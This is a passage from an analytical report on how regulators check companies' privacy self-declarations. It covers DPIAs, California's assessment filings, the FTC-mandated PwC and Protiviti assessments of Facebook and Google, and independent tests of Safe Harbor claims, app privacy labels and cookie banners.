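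The case also took almost a year from the day the ICO had all four versions, although it concerned only one feature of one app. It involved two rounds of formal demands, a hearing and further written questions. An authority could not examine more than a handful of DPIAs this way at a time.

### What assessments do inside companies

Most DPIAs never reach a regulator, so their value depends on their effect inside the company. Two groups of American studies have conflicting findings on how well this kind of self-regulation works.

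Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan take the more hopeful view. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. The officers said their job was to meet customers' expectations, which went well beyond following rules, and that they had a real say in company decisions. Bamberger and Mulligan credited this partly to the Federal Trade Commission. Its broad powers against unfair and deceptive practices left companies unsure what it would punish next, so they needed someone senior who could think ahead.

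For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, other technologists and lawyers, and found that privacy barely figured in product design and that those who did consider it understood it narrowly. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that policies, training sessions and impact assessments had become symbols of compliance that took the place of actual protection. He drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had found that American courts came to treat an employer's anti-discrimination procedures as evidence that it did not discriminate.

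Both accounts could be accurate for the people interviewed. A privacy officer can gain a say in management decisions while the company's engineers work as before. Each method also biases the result. Leading privacy officers work at companies that take privacy seriously, and they have an incentive to think their work matters. Engineers may not notice a protection that someone else built into their tools, and those who agree to talk to a privacy researcher may not be typical. None of these studies measured what happened to users' data.

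An earlier study by Bamberger and Mulligan, *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), came closer to a direct comparison. It looked at two US government departments that adopted radio-frequency identification chips under the same legal duty to write a privacy impact assessment. The Department of Homeland Security, which had an experienced privacy officer with some standing, took the duty more seriously than the State Department. Two departments are a very small sample, but the result suggests that the value of a DPIA depends largely on the person in charge of it.

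To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare a random sample of DPIAs with the products they cover. They would need to check whether each assessment led to a design change or the team wrote it after the design was fixed, whether the listed safeguards exist, and how often a privacy officer has delayed a launch. Academics can't do this without the companies' consent, but an authority could order companies to hand over the documents. Even 50 DPIAs, with the design records from the same months, would be more informative than another round of interviews.

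### California's annual filing

California has adopted a system that gives the regulator more information, whether or not a company declares a high remaining risk. Its new privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. According to JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations*, a business needs a risk assessment if, among other things, it sells or shares personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses automated technology to make significant decisions about people. It must do the assessment before it starts the processing, or by the end of 2027 if the processing was already under way.

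The main difference from the GDPR is that every business covered by the assessment rules must file something. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists what the filing contains.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Sent without a request | The DPIA, if high risk remains | Number of assessments for each type of processing, and the categories of data involved |
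| Sent on request | The DPIA | The full report, within 30 days |
| Who vouches for it | No named person | A responsible executive, under penalty of perjury |

The agency's draft of November 2024 would have made businesses submit a shortened version of each assessment, but the agency dropped this after public comments. It also dropped a requirement to identify how each safeguard addresses the harms in the assessment. That was a loss, because a reader needs this link to tell whether the safeguards deal with the listed harms. Feakins and colleagues found the same link missing from an AI developer's safety framework.

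What remains is closer to a tally than a summary, but it is still useful. If a company that obviously sells personal data reports no assessments for selling it, the agency knows to check that company first. European authorities have had no comparable tally since the GDPR ended general notification. The agency could also request full reports at random, which would give it the sample that researchers lack.

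The agency can learn almost nothing about an assessment's quality from the filing, though. Snap could truthfully have certified that it had assessed My AI before the launch. The threat of perjury may deter an executive from inventing an assessment, but it won't improve a poor one. Much will depend on how often the agency asks for the full reports, which businesses must keep for at least five years, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

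The California Privacy Protection Agency's (2026) rules for cybersecurity audits are stricter about evidence. They apply to certain businesses that handle large amounts of personal data or trade in it. Auditors must base their findings on documents, interviews, sampling and tests, and may not rely mainly on statements by management. The audit report must also explain why that evidence justifies the findings. These requirements rule out the circular attestation that Gray described.

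The auditor may still be an employee, but the chief auditor must then report to an executive who does not run the cybersecurity programme and who sets the auditor's pay. No auditor, internal or external, may audit work they helped to design. The audit report goes to the executive in charge of cybersecurity. The agency receives only a certificate that the audit took place and that the business did not try to influence it.

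Businesses with revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit reports by 1 April 2028, and the smallest have until 2030. The first risk-assessment filings, covering 2026 and 2027, are also due on 1 April 2028. Skadden's *California's Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026) advises companies to start now so that they can fix problems before they have to disclose anything. If many do, the filing requirement will have done some good before the agency reads any filings.

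## Privacy assessors hired by Facebook and Google

A regulator that is short of inspectors can order a company to hire one. In the US, the FTC ordered Google to do this in 2011 and Facebook in 2012. Parts of the assessors' reports are now public, so outsiders can see some of what the assessors tested and missed. In 2020 the FTC imposed stricter rules on Facebook's assessor, so assessments under the two sets of rules can be roughly compared.

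### What the FTC expected

The FTC had accused Facebook of deceiving users about how much of their information would stay private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). To settle the case, Facebook agreed to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside professional assess it every two years. Google accepted similar terms. The assessments were to continue for 20 years, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019).

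Supporters thought these assessments would make up for the FTC's limited resources, Gray writes. An FTC enforcement official predicted that a single assessment might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies kept the commitments in their privacy policies. In a 2012 letter to a privacy group, the FTC called the reviews "privacy audits".

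The orders required only a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks, which is a weaker duty than protecting people's privacy to a reasonable standard. To punish a breach, the government would have to prove in court that a programme was unreasonable, and experts did not agree on what a reasonable one looked like. The Justice Department, rather than the FTC, would normally bring the case. Gray argues that these weaknesses made the outside assessments more important.

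### How an assessment worked

Google and Facebook each chose their own assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and both chose the accounting firm PwC. Their contracts with PwC are not public, but a letter from 2015 shows that PwC considered itself to be working for Facebook. The FTC had written to Facebook with a question about PwC's work. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it, though it offered to speak to the FTC directly.

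Google and Facebook also each chose the type of review, and both chose attestation. In its reply to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said that nine statements by management, known as assertions, defined its privacy programme and that 61 controls supported them. A control is a policy or procedure meant to reduce a risk, such as privacy training for new staff.

The assessors judged both companies against criteria the companies had written themselves, although the American accountants' institute had already published a detailed set of privacy criteria that they could have used. Facebook told the FTC that it had used the institute's criteria as its benchmark, but Gray found little trace of them in Facebook's assertions.

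PwC then tested the controls. In an accountant's report, "testing" can mean inspecting records, watching a process, or asking an employee whether the control exists. MLex reports that an assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and that a written policy often counted as evidence. A congressional aide told MLex that assessors would check whether new employees attended privacy training but not whether they followed the rules afterwards.

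The FTC released the assessors' reports with heavy redactions, but it published in full the compliance reports that the companies wrote about themselves. Gray considers the legal grounds for this difference unclear. She worked from the redacted reports, so some of the material she lists as missing may be in the redacted passages. She also described her paper as a work in progress.

### Google's seven points

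In Gray's summary, PwC assessed Google on seven points:

- It has a written privacy programme.
- Particular employees work on the programme.
- It has a process for assessing privacy risks and tries to reduce them.
- It has procedures for dealing with the risks it identifies.
- It monitors whether the programme works.
- It has contracts with outside companies that are capable of protecting privacy.
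- It adjusts the programme when its business changes.

PwC's evidence about Google included a public privacy policy, training for some employees, privacy settings for users and a form for managers to fill in when a privacy problem came up. Almost any large company with a legal department could provide all of this, and none of it shows what Google did with anyone's data.

The public version of the 2012 report was 22 pages long and covered everything from email and YouTube to self-driving cars. Gray quotes Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law professor who had published his own critique of the assessments in 2016. Hoofnagle asked how such a short document could account for all the data Google collected through its products.

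Gray found no sign that PwC had mapped how personal data moved through either company, which is usually the central task of a privacy audit. PwC also did not seem to have examined whether users understood what they were agreeing to, or whether the companies kept promises they made outside their official policies. A later Google report mentioned the company's purchase of Motorola but excluded Motorola's compliance for more than a year after the deal.

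The FTC sued Google for breaking the terms of their agreement less than a year after Google signed it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. PwC's report covered that period and concluded that Google had "implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program". The public version of the report does not mention Safari.

Around the same time, Ireland's data protection authority did its own review of Facebook. It published two audit reports and required 45 specific changes. Facebook told the FTC that this review gave its privacy work a "substantial boost". A regulator's assessment can also be too lenient, but in this case the regulator chose the questions.

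### The warning about device makers

PwC gave Facebook favourable opinions in 2013, 2015 and 2017. But in the 2013 report it warned about phone and device makers, which could retrieve information from Facebook profiles for their own versions of the app. Facebook required these companies to be certified first, but gave PwC little evidence that it checked the information they provided. PwC wrote that the lack of comprehensive monitoring made it harder to detect wrongly applied privacy settings.

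Facebook responded by changing the control for the next two assessments. It no longer promised to validate the device makers' compliance and only required them to agree to its data use policy. PwC tested the new control and found no exceptions. According to MLex, a Facebook vice-president explained this in a 2018 letter to Senator Ron Wyden.

That June, The New York Times had reported that some device makers could see information even about users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. Facebook said its order allowed this because the device makers counted as service providers.

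The episode is the clearest evidence of what was wrong with the assessments. Even with the limited method the order allowed, PwC had noticed a real weakness and told the FTC about it. But because Facebook wrote the standard, it could remove the criticism without fixing the weakness. More thorough testing of the new control would only have confirmed that the device makers had signed.

The FTC did read the later reports, and after those of 2015 and 2017 it asked how PwC had treated companies that Facebook had bought. PwC replied in 2015 that it had left out affiliates that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. Facebook introduced a new control for acquisitions that year, so the question may have helped. In 2017, the FTC set out its understanding of what PwC had tested, and Facebook confirmed it. PwC wrote a short letter saying that Facebook's description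 matched its report.

The FTC could have demanded more from Facebook. Facebook had to answer its inquiries within ten days and keep any material that called its compliance into question. In 2017 the FTC accused Upromise, a college savings service, of submitting assessments that were too narrow, and required it to get advance approval for the scope and design of future ones. But examining a company of Facebook's size this way would have taken many of the staff hours that the assessments were meant to save. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do oversight "on the cheap".

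A favourable report can also make it harder to act against a company later. In a 2015 data security case, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault security that an outside assessor had approved.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that used Facebook data to profile American voters. EPIC, the privacy group that went to court for the unredacted assessments, says the firm collected the data between 2014 and 2016, affecting as many as 87 million users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified that executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, according to CBS News. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time.

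PwC's third report concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" throughout the period from February 2015 to February 2017. Facebook's executives knew about the misuse for about 14 of those 24 months.

The public version does not show whether Facebook told PwC about the misuse. If it did not, PwC needed other ways to find out, such as searching incident records or interviewing staff whom management had not suggested. Some employees had been worried for years, and one later told The Guardian that in 2011 and 2012 he had urged senior executives to use their contractual right to audit outside developers. If Facebook did tell PwC, the standard was at fault, because misuse on this scale did not count against the controls.

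In the simple inspection model, Facebook was certain to be checked every two years, so p, the chance of a check, was 1. The weak point was d, the chance that a check would find a fault. Press reports led the FTC to investigate Google in 2012 and Facebook in 2018.

### PwC changes its opinion

PwC's next report, for the two years to February 2019, was very different. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* quotes it at length. PwC found that Facebook had not properly authorised the developers who built products on its platform, had not properly vetted its own new features and had mismanaged privacy training. PwC also found that Facebook lacked a suitable procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outside companies.

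PwC said it could not complete its work, but that if it had, it would have found Facebook's privacy controls not effective enough to give reasonable assurance. It sent the report to Facebook on 6 June 2019. By then the FTC had been investigating for more than a year, Zuckerberg had appeared before Congress, and privacy groups had attacked PwC for its 2017 opinion.

In July 2019, the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement over breaches of the earlier order. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, which the Justice Department put at $55.8 billion. The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too weak.

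Vladeck, who had once promoted the assessments, told MLex that the FTC would now "probably" write the orders differently. The FTC had already begun to review its approach by then.

### The 2020 order

A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020. The new order changed the assessor's job and much else at Facebook, as the FTC (2019) explained when it announced the terms:

- The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests itself, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions.
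- It must identify gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead it.
- A new privacy committee of the board approves the company's compliance officers, and only the committee can remove them.
- Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify compliance every quarter. If a certification is false, they risk civil and criminal penalties as individuals.

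The order is also far more specific about what the privacy programme must contain. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* sets out the rules for outside apps and websites. Each developer must certify every year why it needs each type of data. If it does not, Facebook must cut off its access. Facebook must also monitor developers with manual reviews and automated scans, and must audit or test their compliance at least once a year.

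These rules address the weakness that the device makers exposed. The FTC's order now requires Facebook to monitor app developers, so Facebook can no longer respond to criticism of its monitoring by dropping it and collecting signatures instead. The developers' annual certifications are still self-assessments, but Facebook now has to check them.

Facebook still proposed its own assessor, as it had under the old system, although its board committee, the FTC and the Justice Department had to agree. Gray had suggested that the FTC hire and direct assessors itself and make the company pay. She expected the agency to worry about a law that restricts how it can use money not granted by Congress, but argued that the law did not prevent this arrangement.

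### What Protiviti found

The new assessor was Protiviti, a consulting firm. Its first report covered the six months from late October 2020 and ran to more than 230 pages. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) describes a redacted executive summary that MLex obtained. Protiviti said it had worked independently, without relying on management's assertions, and had based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body.

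It called the programme's scope "appropriately comprehensive" and said the foundations were in place, but that gaps and weaknesses meant "substantial additional work" was needed. It also said Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas and still had to build up independent standards and oversight of its product teams.

Some of its more specific conclusions were favourable. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that Facebook had set up processes to get users' consent before creating facial recognition templates, and had taken steps to stop targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had supplied for account security.

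The redactions hide the individual gaps and how many documents and interviews Protiviti used. In its covering letter, Facebook (2021) compared the amount of work Protiviti did with PwC's for 2015 to 2017, but the public copy omits the figures. The FTC had little choice about the redactions because, under a 2019 Supreme Court decision, it must accept a company's claim that information is confidential unless it can show that the company does not treat it that way.

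### Did the stricter rules make the difference?

PwC's 2019 report makes it harder to credit the new rules for Protiviti's findings being tougher than those in PwC's 2017 report.

| | PwC, 2015–2017 | PwC, 2017–2019 | Protiviti, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in force | 2012 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Could rely mainly on management's assertions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Situation | Misuse not yet public | FTC investigation under way | New order, rebuilt programme |
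| Conclusion | Controls effective | Controls not effective, had PwC finished | Foundations in place, with gaps and weaknesses |

PwC went from a favourable opinion to a damning one under the same order, most likely because of outside pressure. It knew that the FTC and Congress were examining the same facts and that another favourable opinion could embarrass it. Facebook's controls may also have worsened, but PwC criticised basic matters, such as vetting developers, where problems went back years. An assessor that is free to rely on management can still be critical when it expects someone else to check.

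The order also required Protiviti to look for gaps and weaknesses, whereas PwC had been giving an overall opinion on whether the controls worked. The programme Protiviti examined was only six months old, because Facebook had decided to start again instead of repairing the old one. Almost any assessor would have found gaps in it. Facebook had predicted this in its own compliance report, and its chief privacy officer described Protiviti's report as the first step in a long process in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021).

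Penalties had changed as well. In 2018, Gray warned that the threat of huge fines for breaking FTC orders was often exaggerated, since a court might count a long-running failure either as a single violation or as one for each day. After paying $5 billion, Facebook had good reason to take the next order seriously, and being open about early problems was much safer than hiding them.

One company and three reports are not enough to separate these effects. Logic supports ending reliance on management's assertions more strongly than this comparison does, because an assessor can't discover that a statement is false by rereading it. The device-maker episode is better evidence for a related change, which is to stop letting the company choose the standard. That evidence doesn't depend on comparing different years, because the record shows that Facebook changed the standard and the criticism disappeared.

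A fault in how Facebook limited apps' access to data shows how much an assessor might still miss. After the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Zuckerberg promised that apps would lose access to a person's data if that person had not used them for three months. Facebook introduced the limit in April 2018. In June 2020, one of its engineers noticed that the code did not apply the limit to every kind of request. An app could still use one person's login to request data about a friend who had stopped using the app. Facebook reported the fault to the FTC 13 days after the engineer found it.

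The leak had lasted more than two years, including the last ten months of the period covered by PwC's 2019 report. Interviews and policies would not have revealed it, because the staff believed that the limit worked. An assessor who left one account idle for three months and then checked whether an app could still read it might have seen the limit work and missed the leak. Finding it required reading the code or thinking to test requests made through a friend.

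### The FTC reopens the order

In May 2023, the FTC voted 3–0 to begin changing the 2020 order. It cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found, along with the leak to unused apps and faults in a messaging service for children. Unlike PwC's earlier favourable opinions, this assessor's findings helped the agency justify action.

The FTC proposed to stop Facebook, by then renamed Meta, from launching new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the company's privacy programme fully complied. It also wanted to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. The launch condition resembles the one the UK regulator proposed for Snap's chatbot, except that a private assessor would give the permission. That would put the assessor under much more pressure, because a critical report, which currently causes Meta some embarrassment and extra work, could hold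 up every product the company wanted to release.

Meta (2024) answered with an 847-page filing. Meta claims in a heading that the assessor's 2023 report "affirms" the programme's original design, but the text under the heading is redacted. The FTC and Meta have both cited the assessor to support their positions, and the public can't check either claim. The later report may be more favourable because Meta fixed the problems, or Meta may just have quoted the better parts.

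The dispute has since centered on whether the FTC has the power to change the order. At a hearing in November 2024, Meta's lawyer disputed the allegations but argued that the agency lacked that power even if they were true (transcript in FTC, 2024). In *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (FTC, 2025), the commissioners decided that they had it.

Meta had also asked the federal court that approved the settlement to stop the FTC. The judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the agreement, but an appeals court disagreed in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In April 2026, the government asked the judge to reject Meta's renewed attempt, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*. Meta's lawyer told the judge in November 2026 that his court alone had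 authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Three and a half years after the FTC's vote, the 2020 order was still in force without the proposed changes.

In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury found in September 2026 that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The lies concerned privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the outside investigation of app developers that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The next month, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*, 2026), which is five times the FTC's penalty.

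## What independent tests of privacy self-declarations found

PwC mostly checked whether Facebook and Google had the privacy procedures they described. Outside researchers can't see a company's procedures, but they can compare its public statements about privacy with what its website or app does.

Independent tests have covered three kinds of privacy self-declaration: certifications under the transatlantic Safe Harbor scheme, privacy labels in Apple's and Google's app stores, and website notices about cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser.

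| Declaration | Compared with | Sample | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor certifications, 2008 | Official list and company websites | 1,109 current members | 69% |
| iPhone app labels, 2022 | Data leaving the phone | 5,102 apps | 67% |
| Google Play labels, 2023 | The apps' own privacy policies | 40 apps | Nearly 80% |
| Cookie notices, 2022 | Cookies in the browser | 29,398 websites | 95% |
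| "Reject" buttons, 2024 | Cookies in the browser after a refusal | 16,231 websites | 65% |

Ranking these rates makes little sense, because a "problem" can be anything from one cookie missing from a list to an app that sends out the user's location after its developer declared that it collects no data.

### Safe Harbor

The European Commission accepted the Safe Harbor scheme in 2000, and the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015. The scheme let an American company receive personal data from the EU if it certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. The department published a list of members but did not certify them itself.

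In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the consultancy Galexia, Connolly (2008) checked every entry on that list. The list had 1,597 entries in October 2008, but only 1,109 were current members. Most of the rest were companies that had let their certification lapse. Connolly then looked on each current member's website for a privacy policy that mentioned Safe Harbor and told people which independent body would hear their complaints. Only 348 members had one.

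Some of the tests were strict. Connolly failed 107 members for choosing expensive arbitrators, some of whom charged up to $1,200 an hour, and 151 for making people log in or write to the company to see its policy. Even without those two tests, at most 606 members (55%) would have passed.

The study covered only one of the seven principles, and Connolly did not examine how any company handled data. Some policies that passed were two sentences long. A company could therefore pass this test and still break most of the rules.

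Connolly also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year. Private certification schemes did not prevent this, since 36 of the 206 also had a current Safe Harbor seal from a scheme such as TRUSTe.

The websites and the department's list were public throughout, so anyone could have found these false claims by comparing them. The failure was in checking and following up. Two reviews for the European Commission had already criticised the scheme, and the World Privacy Forum says that Connolly's study found the same problems. In a later paper for the European Parliament, Galexia reported some improvement in compliance and enforcement, but said that false claims remained common.

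The scheme also gave companies a reason to say little. The FTC could act against a member that broke a published promise, but the Commission's 2004 review concluded that the FTC had no authority over a member that had published none.

### Following data out of a phone

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020. Developers list the data that their app collects and the purposes, and Apple says it has not verified what they write. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, built a system to compare the labels with what the apps do. It works in five steps:

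1. The researchers install the app on an iPhone from which they have removed Apple's restrictions, so that they can watch what the app asks the phone for.
2. Software taps buttons and fills in boxes for three minutes. The system records any sensitive data the phone gives the app. The TED app, for example, asked for the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies track the same phone across different apps.
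3. A second tool decrypts and records the app's internet traffic. The same code appeared in TED's traffic, which proved that it had left the phone. Apple counts data as "collected" only if it leaves the device.
4. A machine-learning model estimates the purpose from clues such as who owns the server that received the data and which part of the app requested it.
5. The system compares each item of data and its purpose with the label.

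Xiao and colleagues used TED only to illustrate the matching. Centre Laser Pro, an app for beauty treatments, is an example of a mismatch. According to its label, it collected no data, but it sent the user's precise location and an identifier to a server owned by Appy Pie, which had built the app. Appy Pie used this data for marketing.

Of the 5,102 apps tested, 3,423 (about two-thirds) had at least one mismatch, and 3,281 sent out data that the label left out completely. The researchers had picked apps that requested sensitive data, or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. This made them more likely to find faults, so the two-thirds rate can't be assumed to hold for all iPhone apps.

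However, the system missed many mismatches. Four students who explored 81 apps by hand found mismatches in 64, while the automated system flagged 49. The system often could not get past a login screen that asked for a security code. About one in ten of the mismatches it reported was a false alarm.

Stopper and Caltrider (2023) used a much simpler method in *See No Evil*, the Mozilla Foundation's review of Google's labels. They compared the labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies. Mozilla reported that nearly 80% of the labels were false or misleading (*Data privacy labels for most top apps in Google Play Store*).

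A privacy policy is also a self-declaration, though, so a conflict shows that one of the two is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. Google's form was also partly at fault, because a developer could follow the instructions exactly and still mislead users. According to The Record, Google let developers define data sharing very narrowly and leave out data they considered anonymous.

### Where the trail ends

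Traffic capture shows what data leaves the phone and where it goes first. The researchers can't see what the company then does with the data on its own servers.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of two of Apple's own apps, Contacts and News, which both collect a device identifier. According to their labels, only News links it to the user's identity. The traffic can look the same in both cases because any linking happens on the server, so the researchers did not test that part of any label.

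The same applies to how long a company keeps data, whether it deletes data when asked and whom it passes data to. The study found that 273 apps with faulty labels sent data to 22 registered data brokers (companies that sell personal information), but it could not trace the data any further.

Some apps can't be tested this way. Of the 6,332 apps the researchers tried to run, about a fifth crashed because they would not work on a modified phone or with monitoring tools attached.

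In the simple inspection model, d is the chance that a check finds the fault. It is fairly high for a claim about what leaves the phone and close to zero for a claim about the server. Testing more phones would not change that. A regulator can go further than researchers if it has staff who know what to look for and the legal power to inspect the servers.

### Cookie notices

*Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues, 2022) tested websites that bought their cookie banners from a few specialist suppliers, chosen because their banners list each cookie and its purpose. An automated browser accepted all cookies, visited up to ten pages of each site and recorded which cookies appeared.

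On 82.5% of the sites, at least one cookie was missing from the banner's list. These omissions account for most of the 95% in the table, and some were probably trivial. More seriously, about 70% of the sites set non-essential cookies before the visitor had made any choice. The researchers could test a refusal on 9,446 sites, all customers of a supplier called Cookiebot. Two-thirds of these sites set at least one cookie of a type the browser had rejected.

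Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, extended the test to 97,000 sites popular in Europe, regardless of who supplied the banner. Their software looked for a "reject" button in each notice and pressed it if there was one. Of the sites with such a button, 65.4% still set advertising or analytics cookies. The University of Amsterdam's *Control your cookies* (2024) describes this as happening "behind the veil of compliance", because a visitor who presses the button sees nothing wrong.

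On Cookiebot sites the rate was 55.2%, down from 66.4% in the earlier study. Bouhoula and colleagues suggest that compliance may have improved slightly, but their stricter threshold could account for the fall. They counted a site only if it set at least two tracking cookies, whereas the earlier study required only one rejected cookie.

They also found that the most popular sites were more likely to offer a "reject" button, but also more likely to ignore a user's refusal. Among sites in the top 1,000 of their country, 70% ignored a refusal, compared with 57% in the least popular group. A regulator that chose which sites to investigate by looking at their banners would tend to miss some of the worst offenders.

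A more recent study, *Breaking the illusion* (2025), found faults in 94.1% of the consent forms it examined, such as pre-ticked boxes or missing information about how to withdraw consent. It compared the forms with the law, so it does not show whether the sites kept the promises in their forms.

### Mistake or deceit

None of these researchers could see what the companies knew, but some of the faults are hard to explain as lies. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues looked at 1.1 million apps on Google Play and found that developers over-reported as well as under-reported the data they collected. A developer gains nothing by declaring collection that does not happen, so at least some developers did not understand the form or their own app.

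Bollinger and colleagues also attribute cookies missing from a site's list to "neglect rather than malice". The cookie banner's supplier scans the site and drafts the list, which becomes wrong if the scan misses a cookie or someone adds one later.

Most apps also contain other companies' ready-made components for advertising, analytics or messaging, and the developer must declare whatever data these collect. Some suppliers publish guides to help with this. Xiao and colleagues compared 18 of these guides with the components' traffic and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location data, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label.

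Other cases look worse:

- A trade union's app sent members' social security numbers to a messaging service and did not declare it. The service receives such details only if the developer writes code to send them.
- Developers of 347 apps declared that they needed data to make the app work, when the apps used it for advertising. Xiao and colleagues think some may have done this on purpose, because users accept the first reason more readily.
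- Another 169 apps sent personal data through the phone's web browser, where Apple's rules did not require developers to declare it.
- Some companies had made their own Safe Harbor seals with graphics software.

Even some of these have innocent explanations. In a large company, the person who fills in the label may never have spoken to the person who wrote the code. Bouhoula and colleagues believe that ignored refusals come from "a combination of ignorance and malice", but their data can't show how much each contributes.

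A regulator may not need to decide at the start whether a fault was an honest mistake, because it can tell the company about the fault and test again. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb contacted 500 websites about their cookie banners in May 2021, and that 42% had fixed the problems by August. A quick correction does not prove that the mistake was honest, but the companies worth investigating are those that keep the fault after receiving a precise description of it, because they can no longer claim they didn't know about it.

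### Labels are not impact assessments

A regulator can't infer from these rates how many of the documents it receives are wrong. Safe Harbor is the closest comparison, because companies certified themselves to a government department and the FTC could punish a false promise. App labels are submitted to a private store, and cookie notices are shown to website visitors, who mostly want to dismiss them.

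A DPIA is a longer and more considered document. A privacy officer or lawyer has often worked on it, and its writers know that the regulator can demand it. They are probably more careful about basic facts than someone filling in a form to get an app into a store. But much of a DPIA consists of judgements about risk and descriptions of internal safeguards, which no crawler can test. The researchers picked labels and cookies partly because they were easy to check.

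The studies show that simple public statements are often wrong when nobody checks them, and can stay wrong for years. Regulators reading longer documents could therefore pick out the claims that are easy to check and test those before spending time on the rest. For instance, anyone who opened Snap's chatbot as a new user could have noticed that the on-screen warning listed in its DPIAs was gone.

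### Sweeps by regulators

Automated tests need few resources. Bouhoula and colleagues ran theirs on a single desktop computer, which tested about 300 websites an hour, roughly the number of inspections France's CNIL carries out in a year. An inspection covers far more than cookies, but a small authority could check almost everyone on claims that a machine can test.

Bouhoula and colleagues warn that authorities can't base fines directly on the software's findings and must confirm each one by hand, because on average about 9% of the violations it reported were false alarms. Their test of "reject" buttons alone flagged 10,615 sites, so a regulator that ran these checks would still lack the people to follow them up.

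The UK's ICO avoided this problem by relying mostly on letters. In January 2025, it said it had tested the country's 200 most popular websites and raised concerns with 134 of them (ICO, 2025). It then extended the tests to the top 1,000. It checked whether sites set advertising cookies before visitors could choose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether sites respected a refusal.

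By December, 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed, according to the ICO (2025). Only 415 of them had passed at the first attempt, and the other 564 passed after the ICO contacted them and they changed their practices. The remaining 21 sites were still failing. The ICO issued preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 cases. Its investigation of Snap's chatbot alone had taken about as long as the review of all 1,000 sites.

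The ICO also persuaded the suppliers of cookie banners to make their standard settings compliant. This could be the most efficient part of the exercise, because these suppliers serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. Dimova and colleagues found that up to 2024 the suppliers had hardly responded to enforcement and that website owners had made most of the improvements.

It is too early to call the sweep a complete success. The 979 passes are the ICO's own count, based on each site's most recent test, and a site that passed can start breaking the rules again the next day. The ICO says it will keep testing. But it reported no fines, so sites faced no penalty for breaking the rules until its letter arrived.

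Outsiders also can't easily repeat the exercise, because the ICO withheld the dataset of the 1,000 websites when someone asked for it (*IC-479478-B9S0*, 2026).

A later test appears to contradict the ICO. ALT Agency, a web agency in Birmingham, tested 200 well-known British websites and found that 120 set tracking cookies before visitors had consented, according to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*. The agency has a commercial interest in finding faults, but both results could be correct because it counted analytics cookies, while the ICO looked only at advertising cookies. Testing the same sites and counting the two types of cookie separately would show whether the results conflict.

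Fines may also influence companies that the regulator never contacts. At the end of 2021, the CNIL fined Google and Facebook for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Using archived web pages, Dimova and colleagues found that 16% more French sites had a "reject" button by March 2022, and that the number kept rising until September. Across 30 European countries, the share of banners with such a button rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024.

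Across 23 countries, "reject" buttons were more common where the authority had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and especially where it had published guidance (0.62). These correlations don't prove that the authorities caused the difference, and one of the study's authors works for such an authority, the CNIL. Slovakia reached 43% without a single recorded case, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere.

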